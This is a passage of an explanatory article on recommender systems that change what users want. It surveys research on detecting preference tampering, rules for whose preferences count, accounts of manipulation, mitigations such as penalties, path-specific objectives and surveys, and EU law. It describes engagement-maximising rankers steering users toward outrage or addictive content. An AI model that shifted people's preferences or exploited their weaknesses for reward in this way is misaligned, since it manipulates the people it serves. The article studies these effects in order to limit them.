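3. Train a second ranker on the same data but without credit for reward that comes from changed preferences, and compare what the two rankers recommend to the same people.

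It is good evidence of tampering if the deployed ranker shows the preference-changing items more often than the second ranker does, mainly to the people whose preferences those items would change. If the two rankers behave alike, the deployed one isn't choosing items for their effect on preferences, even if the items do change what people want.

The first two stages need permission to run experiments and ask users questions. The third needs the ranker's reward, its training data and code, and logs showing each candidate's score and chance of selection. It also needs a great deal of computing power. Outsiders can't get all of this without the company's cooperation or a legal right of access.

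The third stage is also the hardest to do properly. Setting γ to 0 in the second ranker would remove harmless planning too. The researchers would instead need something like Farquhar and colleagues' training method, which uses an estimate of how preferences would have developed without the system.

Even then, the test could miss the effects of choosing between versions by A/B test. To look for those effects, researchers would need the company's record of past A/B tests, including the versions that lost, and some measure of how each version affected its users' preferences.

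## When a change of preference counts as harm

Even if researchers proved that a ranker had changed what someone wants, they still wouldn't know whether it had harmed that person. They can't simply judge the result by the person's preferences, because the ranker changed those preferences.

### One change, two tastes

Suppose a viewer called Maya watches comedy every evening. For the next ten evenings, her streaming app can keep showing her comedy or switch to classical concerts, which bore her at first. After three concerts, her taste changes permanently. The table gives invented ratings out of 10.

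| | An evening of comedy | An evening of classical music |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by her earlier taste | 6 | 2 |
| Rated by her later taste | 3 | 8 |

Ten evenings of comedy are worth 60 by Maya's earlier taste and ten concerts only 20, so the change was a loss. By her later taste, the concerts are worth 80 and the comedy 30, so it was a large gain. If we score each evening by her taste at the time, comedy totals 60 and the concerts total 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62, nearly a tie. Someone who trusts neither taste could use another measure, such as how well Maya sleeps or how much she learns, but would then be deciding for her what is good for her.

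If the comedy were ordinary news and the concerts were posts that make Maya furious, with every number kept the same, the totals wouldn't change, but far more people would object. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues make this point with two examples. A system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Diana doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule that uses only the ratings and the probabilities has to treat them alike. If Bob's change is bad and Diana's is good, the rule gets one of them wrong. Even Diana's case is debatable, since nudging her may be paternalistic.

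### Eight answers to whose preferences count

To compare such rules, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It keeps the states s and actions a of an ordinary MDP but differs in three ways:

- it adds cognitive states θ, which include anything that affects how the person rates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and mood;
- its transition probabilities are P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as their situation;
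- it has a separate reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ.

An ordinary MDP can also treat taste as part of the state, but it has only one reward function. That function usually scores each step by the person's taste at that moment, which already settles whose preferences count. In a DR-MDP, the designer has to choose explicitly which θ to use when scoring each step. If no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", as Maya's is.

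The next table applies the paper's eight scoring rules to Maya, assuming that without the app she would have kept watching comedy and her taste would have stayed the same.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | Best policy for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste at each moment | Concerts |
| Final reward | The taste she ends up with | Concerts |
| Initial reward | The taste she starts with | Comedy |
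| Myopic reward | Her current taste, for the next evening only | Comedy |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes she would have had without the app | Comedy |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste at each moment, but the app may not alter how her taste develops | Comedy |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the designer selects | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could come to have | Comedy |

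A recommender that learns from clicks by reinforcement learning maximises something close to real-time reward, the rule that leads a system to convert Bob. This rule adds up ratings made before and after a change in tastes as if a 6 meant the same thing in both cases. Bob's earlier self could try to block the conversion by rating it −1,000, but his later self could then rate it +1,000, and the mathematics provides no way to tell which of them is exaggerating.

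Final reward is even more permissive, because it counts only the last opinion. Under this rule, converting Bob is the best policy even if the system acts only once.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the best policy is to keep him believing them and pull him back if he ever changes his mind. The rule doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his initial ambition, the best policy is to persuade him to take up poetry and keep him at it, however miserable it makes him.

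Myopic reward fails in the same way with Derek. It also favours clickbait, because it ignores the later loss of trust.

Two of the rules depend on an estimate of how the person would have developed without the system. Natural shifts reward lets people outgrow their tastes at their own pace, but it does not reward a system for helping them do better than that. Under this rule, Derek also ends up in poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. The constrained rule forbids any policy that alters the person's development. This is safe, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

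A privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right taste, perhaps the one Maya has when she is rested and well informed. But deciding which taste is right is the original problem, and someone has to solve it separately for politics, hobbies and everything else in a feed.

ParetoUD requires agreement. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" (UD) if every reachable θ rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

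EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for all θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ. From the policies that pass, the system uses one that can't be improved for any θ without making it worse for another. For Maya, even one concert fails, because her earlier taste rates it four points below comedy. An opera parody that both tastes rate at 7 would pass. People who will come to disagree strongly with their earlier selves leave such a system very little to do.

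These results come from small, hand-built examples. One failure is enough to show that a rule isn't always safe, but the examples don't show how often each rule would fail on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

### When one person wants two things at once

Maya's two tastes come one after the other, but people can also have conflicting preferences at the same time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest may eat nearly all the crisps while hoping the host won't refill the bowl.

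In their model, an impulsive side of the user reacts to each item, and a considered side thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered side while it still wants more;
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing;
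- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still wants another;
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The considered side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W, because the user gets nothing from them and could be doing something else. So

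session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

considered value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the considered value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The next table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten items and gains one unit from each.

| Moreishness, p | Average session length | Considered value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
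| 0.91 | about 20 | about 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

In an A/B test, sessions would be 73% longer at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.5, while the value to the user would fall from 9 to 1. Content with no moreishness could produce the same 19-item session if people wanted 19 items of it, and then the value would be 19. Session length alone can't distinguish these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, engagement peaks where the user's considered value reaches zero.

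Their platform tries to make users happy and treats long sessions as evidence that it has. Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content is often more enjoyable too. If the value of an item rises by 0.4p in the example above, considered value peaks at 11 when p = 0.5. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.93, where considered value is back to zero.

Return visits are better evidence than session length because, in this model, the considered side decides whether to open the app. But they show only whether a visit is worth anything to the user, not how much. A platform that tracked retention would see no change as the value of a visit fell from 10 to 1, and then the user would suddenly quit.

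Small losses also add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that a person may lose only the chance to do the laundry in one unwanted session, but loses a great deal over years of such sessions.

The model treats considered preferences as the person's real ones, which makes it a case of privileged reward. This seems right for choices about crisps, but it is harder to defend for politics, where years of recommendations may also have shaped the person's considered preferences.

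### How hard it is to steer a feed

People can resist a feed by ignoring what they don't want, but this takes foresight, so continuing to use the feed doesn't necessarily mean they have accepted it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight is needed. In this model, each user has a considered side that decides whether to play an item and an impulsive side that decides for how long. The algorithm maximises playing time and uses what people play to infer what kind of user they are.

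Suppose someone wants calm music while working, worth 10 to them per recommendation. A favourite singer is worth 8, because the songs are distracting, but keeps them listening for twice as long. Skipping the singer costs 8 now and teaches the algorithm to suggest calm music later. If other users' behaviour has already tilted the algorithm strongly towards the singer, skipping is worthwhile only if the person's planning horizon is longer than

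r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

A less patient listener plays the singer every time, so the algorithm never learns that they wanted anything else. If the singer were worth 9, the necessary horizon would be 10, though the listener would also lose less by playing the singer.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If each press lowers the listener's utility by 1, the horizon in the example falls from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can signal what they want without refusing the singer every time. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm infers their strategy correctly. Real users presumably have a harder time, so continued use is weak evidence of consent.

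The user's underlying preferences stay fixed in both of these models. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who form habits. Each simulated user values an action by a weighted average,

Q = β Q_goal + (1 − β) Q_habit,

where Q_goal comes from planning ahead and Q_habit from past rewards. A low β means that habit dominates. Under a recommender that maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term reward too often, which is how the study defines addiction. Users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left the platform, and few users of either kind settled into moderate use. Adding a module that discouraged long sessions reduced addiction, although many users eventually left under the first version of it. The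 simulation shows that pursuing engagement can strengthen a habit at the expense of a person's goals, but it includes no data from real people.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

People may also object to how a recommender changed them, even if the result did them no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that manipulation usually means influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers disagree about what kind of influence it is, and their accounts differ on whether a feed that leads Maya from news to outrage manipulates her.

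One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as people imagine. A feed seldom bypasses reason, since Maya sees each headline and decides whether to click. A looser version that counts any non-rational influence would be far too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

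Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits recommenders better. Maya knows that the app chooses her posts, but she can't tell whether it chose one because it will make her angrier next month. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. They find it hard to say how much the person has to know, since even engineers may not understand what their system has learned. Defining manipulation as hidden influence also leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious to the target but which most people would call manipulative. A stream of unwanted notifications is similar.

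A third account focuses on deception or playing on a person's weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series because they will keep watching to justify the time already spent. Moreish content also plays on a weakness. A ranker can exploit this weakness without any concept of weakness, by learning which videos people fail to stop watching.

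In Michael Klenk's account, manipulation depends on the influencer's attitude. A manipulator chooses a method of influence because it works, without regard for whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk called this "careless influence" and argued that it can be done openly. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk dropped the word "careless" because it suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan meticulously. Klenk now calls the account the indifference view.

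Most of these accounts were written with people in mind, and many require an intention to influence. A recommender has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests attributing intention to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects.

Another option is to define intention by how the system behaves. Carroll and colleagues (2023) say a system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning how that effect serves its objective. One sign is that its policy would change if its actions had different consequences. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploited tampering applies a similar idea to effects on preferences. Under these definitions, a purely myopic ranker would not count as intending to change Maya's preferences, even if it changed them as much as a ranker that plans ahead.

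The remaining option is to stop requiring intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* requires only that an influence be non-accidental. Recommenders meet this condition because their effects follow from what they optimise for. The indifference view then applies easily. A ranker trained on engagement shows Maya a post because it predicts that she will click, whether or not the post gives her any reason to care about its subject.

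But the same is true when that ranker shows her a concert she grows to love. Under the indifference view, nearly all engagement-based ranking is therefore manipulative, even when it changes people in ways they are glad of. That is a reason to keep the questions of manipulation and harm separate, since an indifferent ranker can do people good by luck. A myopic ranker can also harm people without manipulating them in any deliberate sense.

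### The case for changing people's tastes

Teachers, editors and friends change what people like all the time, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a system for ordering maths exercises would be useless if it couldn't change what students believe, and that someone could ask a recommender to make them more interested in maths. They reject definitions that treat every significant change of preference as manipulation, because preferences change anyway and many of the changes are good.

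Preventing change can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what its user wants at the start. If he begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A music app that froze people's tastes at 16 would do a similar but less serious harm.

Some defenders of nudges argue that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a feed has to put some post at the top. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Jones, who is on a crowded underground train with a rival for the same job. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a platform can't avoid influencing Maya, but that doesn't justify choosing the influence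 that earns the most from her.

Autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions, doesn't settle the matter either. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more career options and makes her better at examining her own choices. The manipulation briefly overrides her judgement but eventually makes her more autonomous. Many people would still prefer the teacher to have persuaded her openly, which suggests that a good outcome doesn't remove every objection to the method.

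A teacher can usually explain why a subject is worth the effort, and a student can argue back, but a ranker trained on engagement cannot give such an explanation. A newspaper editor also wants to sell papers, but every reader sees the same front page and critics can respond to it. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies using personalised targeting may produce too many versions to monitor or recover later as evidence.

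The size of a platform matters too, because a large one could push millions of people in one direction without any of them seeing what the others saw, whereas a friend with strong opinions influences only a handful. According to the encyclopedia, systematic political manipulation may weaken democratic institutions. Carroll and colleagues add that if people depend on a search engine for their options, its power to hide results can amount to coercion.

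Both of Maya's standards are weaker for children. A ten-year-old's tastes are supposed to change, so the earlier ones are a poor guide, and the feed may have produced the later ones. Parents and teachers normally decide what is good for the child instead, but a platform that profits from the child's attention has a much weaker claim to do so. Livella and colleagues describe compulsive social media use as a public health concern, particularly among adolescents, and cite research linking it to depression and anxiety. Their simulation doesn't model age.

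Platforms could also ask people which changes they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking, for example, how much time someone would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. If Maya says in advance that she would like to get into classical music, and is glad afterwards that she did, the app does not seem to have harmed her. Approval that comes only afterwards is weaker evidence, because Bob is also happy with his conspiracy theories. Platforms also have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers, and it may be wrong to grant some requests.

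## Design methods that limit preference shifting

An A/B test can detect that a ranker has shifted users' preferences only after the shift has happened. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose predicting the shifts a ranker would cause before it is released, and training it to avoid those that look suspicious.

### Predicting preferences under an untried ranker

A platform's logs contain slates and choices but no preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the preferences, repeating three steps for every point in a user's history:

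1. The network estimates the user's current preferences from all earlier slates and choices.
2. A choice model, the conditional logit described earlier, turns those preferences and the next slate into a probability for each item.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the item the user really picked gets a higher probability.

The trained network can then forecast how a new ranker would affect the same user. The new ranker produces a slate, and the program draws a likely choice from it, adds the slate and the choice to the user's history, and estimates the user's preferences again. Running this simulation many times gives the range of preferences the user might have after, say, ten slates.

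The old ranker has already influenced existing users, so a second network estimates each user's initial preferences from their later choices. The program can then simulate that user from the beginning under a different ranker.

Like any simulator fitted to logs, the network has little data on the unusual sequences a new ranker might produce. Records from many different rankers would help.

### Scoring each choice three times

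Forecasting how a user's preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good and bad changes by naming some preferences that they consider fairly safe. They penalise a ranker whose recommendations suit users only after their preferences have changed.

One safe standard is the user's initial preferences. The other is their "natural" preferences, ideally those they would develop with access to the whole catalogue and full control over what they saw. Nobody can observe these ideal preferences, so Carroll and colleagues instead use those the user would develop under random recommendations.

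Every item the user chooses then gets three scores. Write x for the item chosen at step t, u for the user's preferences at that step, u₀ for their initial preferences and u_nat for their natural ones. The ranker maximises the expected total, over all steps, of

u·x + ν₁ (u₀·x) + ν₂ (u_nat·x),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer chooses. With both set to 0, only engagement counts.

Suppose a feed has turned a comedy fan into someone who prefers outrage. An outrage clip might score 0.9 by the user's current preferences, −0.2 by their initial ones and 0.1 by their natural ones. A comedy clip might score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. A ranker that maximises engagement shows the outrage clip, but one that adds the three scores with equal weights shows the comedy clip, which totals 1.9 against 0.8. This second ranker therefore has much less to gain from changing the user's preferences.

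### What the penalty achieved in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle. An item scores 1 if it matches the user's taste exactly and −1 if it lies on the opposite side. All users start near 130°. Users whose tastes are near 270° choose most predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users' tastes there. Users also tend to adopt whatever tastes they expect the feed to satisfy.

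The prediction network learned from 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with a quarter held back for checking. But for the main comparison, the rankers trained directly on the simulated users so errors in the network couldn't affect the result. The table gives total scores averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

| Ranker | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
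|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL earned 31% more engagement than the myopic ranker, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement by 30% compared with unpenalised RL, leaving it about 8% below the myopic ranker's. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would agree if they compared it with unpenalised RL.

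The penalised RL ranker's recommendations also suited users' old tastes better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). This is good if the feed caused the change in taste, but irritating for users whose tastes changed on their own.

A real platform couldn't train an untested ranker on its users, so it would have to train the ranker on the prediction network instead. This also worked in the simulation. When Carroll and colleagues tested rankers trained this way on the simulated users, the penalised ranker had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one had 3.36.

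The network was less reliable at estimating how bad a ranker was. It estimated that the unpenalised RL ranker in the table would score 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. Its estimates still put the rankers in the right order, but a company that looked only at the estimate for this ranker would have thought it fairly harmless.

All the evidence for the method comes from simulation. The researchers built the environment so that RL would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they point out that this may not happen in some real settings. They also assume that the choice model is known. Without an assumption of this kind, the network couldn't separate a change in what people want from a change in how they choose. The network's predictions stayed close to the best possible when the choice model was somewhat wrong, and got worse when it was further off. Engineers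 would have some warning, because a wrong choice model also predicts clicks less well.

### Are random recommendations natural?

Random recommendations are a debatable stand-in for having no recommender. They remove the ranker's influence but keep the catalogue's. If half the videos on a platform are about football, half of a random feed will be too, and the "natural" preferences will lean toward football. People without a recommender would also search, ask friends or follow a few channels rather than watch videos at random.

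Any such standard can create its own incentives. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which tests penalties on programs in small artificial worlds, attributes two kinds of unwanted behaviour, interference and offsetting, to the choice of baseline. In a recommender, interference would mean preventing a change the user would have gone through anyway, which the score for initial preferences can reward. Offsetting would mean undoing a welcome change because it wouldn't have happened under random recommendations, for example by steering someone away from a hobby they discovered through the app.

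A penalty also still allows a system to shift preferences if the gain in engagement is large enough to outweigh it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes firm limits instead. A policy would be allowed only if it moved a person's preferences by less than a set amount, at each step and in total, compared with a baseline policy. Another limit would restrict how much conflict the system may create between someone's short-term wants and their longer-term commitments. Both limits would apply regardless of the gain in engagement. The proposal is untested, and somebody would have to choose the limits and find a way to measure both preference change and this conflict.

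### Rewards that ignore the change in the user

Farquhar and colleagues' training method, path-specific objectives, removes the reward for changing a user's preferences instead of adding a penalty to offset it. The system calculates later rewards as if its recommendation had left those preferences unchanged.

Suppose a ranker is about to show someone two posts. She clicks on comedy 50% of the time and on outrage 30% of the time, but seeing one outrage post raises her click rate for outrage to 90%. (The numbers are invented.)

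| First post | Second post | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her preferences had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | Comedy | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Comedy | Outrage | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Outrage | Comedy | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Outrage | Outrage | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

An ordinary non-myopic ranker maximises the third column, so it shows outrage twice. A ranker with a path-specific objective maximises the fourth column, so it shows comedy twice, and the platform gets 0.2 fewer clicks.

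If a friend's messages had already raised her click rate for outrage to 90% before she opened the app, the second ranker would show outrage as well. It responds to the preferences she has but is not rewarded for creating them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot-like agent on its way to an ice cream. The agent could push a person off the path into a river to open a short cut worth 10 points, or go the long way round for 1 point. It goes the long way, but if the person has fallen in by accident, it takes the short cut.

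Preferences can still shift after the incentive is removed. Suppose she had clicked on outrage 60% of the time from the start. Outrage would then be the best choice for the first post, and seeing it would still raise her click rate to 90%. The method is safe only if such side effects are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people have many influences, but that stability could fail if the posts that interest someone most would also radicalise them.

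To calculate the fourth column, the designer has to fill in the preferences that the user would have had. Farquhar and colleagues tried three ways in their news simulation:

- freezing preferences at their starting values;
- assuming a simple rule, by which each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular with them at every step;
- simulating how preferences would develop under a default policy, in this case random recommendations.

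All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the simulated default policy marginally ahead. None added more than 15% to the training time.

This would be much harder on a real platform. The platform would need a way to estimate preferences and a correct causal diagram, and it would have to decide which parts of a person are off limits. It also couldn't check the calculation with an A/B test. Beyond a single step, the calculation combines the effects of showing someone a post with the preferences that same person would have had without seeing it, and no experiment can observe both. The designer has to rely on a simulator or strong assumptions. Like the penalty, the method has been tried only in simulation.

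### Keeping the ranker myopic

A myopic ranker would also show comedy first in the example. It is by far the easiest safeguard to implement because it needs no model of how people change. Most platforms already use myopic rankers, simply because they have never built another kind.

But making a recommender myopic also rules out harmless planning. A path-specific objective can be more selective. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues gave the system no reward for changing users' interests, but rewarded it when good recommendations made users more loyal.

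In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic ranker got 24% less engagement than unpenalised RL. Long-term ranking has produced far smaller gains in live tests, such as a 1.7% increase in podcast listening at Spotify, so platforms may lose only a modest amount of engagement by staying myopic. That may change as they get better at planning ahead.

Myopia is an incomplete safeguard because a myopic ranker can still shift users' preferences by accident. In the same simulation, the myopic ranker pushed users towards the same place on the circle as the RL ranker did, though less strongly. Choosing between myopic rankers by A/B test can also bring back the incentive to shift preferences. Context swapping is meant to prevent this, but in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment it slowed the drift at first and led to more drift in the end.

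The penalty on shifts also works with a myopic ranker. It raised the sum of the three scores from 9.69 to 12.90 and engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. Carroll and colleagues give this result little weight because a ranker that optimises the penalised score only one step at a time behaves somewhat arbitrarily.

### Rewards based on surveys

Platforms have made more progress with the simpler approach of asking people about the recommendations and training the ranker on their answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou. Below some videos, the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and people can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after the person has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

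The app shows a survey question for roughly 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. This yields less than one answer per 10,000 views, while every view produces a watch time, so in ordinary training the behavioural data would outweigh the answers. The engineers therefore gave the survey its own small set of parameters inside the ranker, and used pairs of more and less satisfying videos to align the main ranking with the survey. Kuaishou has deployed the system, which improved measures of satisfaction in live tests and brought business gains.

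Li and colleagues checked the survey answers against behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying. This is somewhat reassuring, though the survey would be redundant if its answers always matched engagement.

Facebook Reels users answer Meta's survey on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta reports that its survey model shows people more niche, high-quality videos, and that engagement, retention and satisfaction all rose. So using survey answers as rewards doesn't have to reduce engagement, but a company is unlikely to launch and publicise a survey model that reduced it.

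*Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points out that the people who answer may also differ from those who don't. One remedy is to give more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. Suppose 500 viewers liked a video and 500 didn't, and that 1% of the first group and 3% of the second answer the survey. The platform gets 5 good answers and 15 bad ones, so only 25% look satisfied. Dividing each count by its response rate gives the true split of 500 and 500. In practice, engineers have to estimate response rates from things they can observe, such as how often someone opens the app, so the correction can fail if annoyance itself makes people answer.

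A more basic problem is that surveys don't remove the incentive to change users. A ranker that plans ahead to get good survey answers still scores higher when users are easy to satisfy. Li and colleagues' question also measures the immediate experience of one video. They distinguish it from questionnaires about long-term interests or values, which would come closer to measuring considered preferences.

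Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by learning a model of a person's preferences, freezing it and using it to calculate the reward. For example, a platform could score March's recommendations with a model fitted to January's survey. A taste that the feed created in February would then not increase the reward. But the model goes out of date as people change for their own reasons, and each new survey includes any changes the feed has caused since the last one.

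### Profiles that people can edit

Meta also lets people correct what its recommender has inferred about them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the "Your Algorithm" and "Tune Your Explore" pages on Instagram. Parts of the system have been running for more than a year, and it now also covers Facebook.

A language model uses a summary of someone's recent activity to generate a list of possible interests in ordinary words, such as "painting" or "reality TV". The system drops any interest without enough supporting activity and shows the person some of the rest. They can remove or add interests, and these edits override later inferences until they change them. When someone adds an interest, the system searches for matching videos, raises their scores and can reserve a place for them near the top of the feed.

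In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. They rejected 41% of the others because they had watched such content without being personally interested in it, and another 29% because the interest had been temporary. A ranker that relied on watch time alone would not have detected either problem.

The edits change which videos people are shown. On average, the system showed a matching video later the same day for 79.6% of the interests a person added. When Guo and colleagues randomly chose a group of users and switched off the parts of the system that deliver such videos to them, a similar measure fell by 33.5 percentage points. Removing an interest seems harder. A stronger filter, which also demoted similar videos, reduced same-day reappearances of unwanted interests by only 11.8% compared with the existing filter.

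The effect on engagement is mixed. Among people who had declared at least one interest, recommendations that matched a declared interest were liked more often than the others (11.55% against 9.90%). But people spent 10% less time on each matching video and skipped slightly more of them within three seconds. This compares different videos, so it doesn't show how editing affects total use. It does suggest that what people ask for differs somewhat from what holds their attention, and that a ranker trained mainly on watch time would favour what holds their attention.

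Someone whose tastes the feed has already changed will probably find the new interests in their profile accurate. The profile does not show whether an interest came from the person or from the recommendations, though letting people compare it with a copy from a year earlier could help. An editable profile also helps only those who edit it, and the rest of their feed still comes from a ranker that learns from behaviour.

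### Users who resist

People can also limit a recommender's effect by clicking less when they notice that it is changing them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyzes what happens when they do.

The model represents an opinion as a number from −1 to 1. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people they know and the recommended item. If they don't click, the average excludes the item. A resisting user starts with some probability of clicking and reduces it, for instance by half, every time their opinion has moved too far from the original.

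A user with no social contacts might give a weight of 0.4 to their original opinion, 0.2 to their current one and 0.4 to the recommended item. Their opinion starts at 0, and the platform keeps recommending items at 1. By the paper's formulas, a user who always clicks ends up at 0.5, and one who clicks half the time averages about 0.27. A user who resists and can't tolerate a drift of 0.5 eventually returns to 0.

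The user returns to their original opinion because they stop clicking altogether. In the model, the click probability can fall but never recover, so the platform loses this user's clicks entirely. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that resisting is still the better choice for someone who cares enough about keeping their opinion. Resisting works less well when the user has social contacts, because friends who keep clicking pass on the platform's influence.

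The results come from theory and simulation, and the model assumes that users' opinions revert once they stop clicking. It also assumes that users remember their original opinion and notice how far they have moved, which would be difficult if the change took two years and felt like a normal part of growing up.

If many users did behave this way, a platform that planned ahead would lose clicks by shifting their preferences too far. It would then have a reason to limit the shift, but only enough to keep users from reacting.

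## Laws on manipulative and addictive recommendation

Legislators rarely regulate changes in what people want, although the law could give platforms a reason to limit even the preference shifts that users never notice. They mostly regulate things that are easier to observe, such as autoplay, late-night notifications and the use of personal data. Two European Union laws come closest to covering preference shifts. The AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce the harm their recommenders may cause.

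### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An AI system breaches it if four conditions hold:

- the system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques;
- their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
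- someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

The test concerns decisions, which makes it hard to apply to a feed that changes preferences. Suppose a feed has slowly given Maya, the comedy viewer, a taste for posts that make her furious. When she opens one, she knows what it is and wants it. A regulator would have to argue either that the feed impaired her judgement earlier, while the taste was forming, or that she can't make an informed decision about a feed when she can't see what it is designed to do. The third condition also requires an estimate of what she would otherwise have chosen, which is as hard to establish as her "natural" preferences.

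A shift that does no significant harm is legal under this article, however large it is. If the feed had turned Maya into a devoted concertgoer by the same hidden means, the fourth condition would not be met. The act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, which matters for feeds because a single session seldom does much damage.

The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when an algorithm has learned the technique by itself. According to the preamble, a company need not intend the significant harm, but it is unclear whether anyone must intend the manipulation. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

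Article 5(1)(b) avoids this problem for some users. It bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is reasonably likely. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it is probably the easier route for a case about children.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

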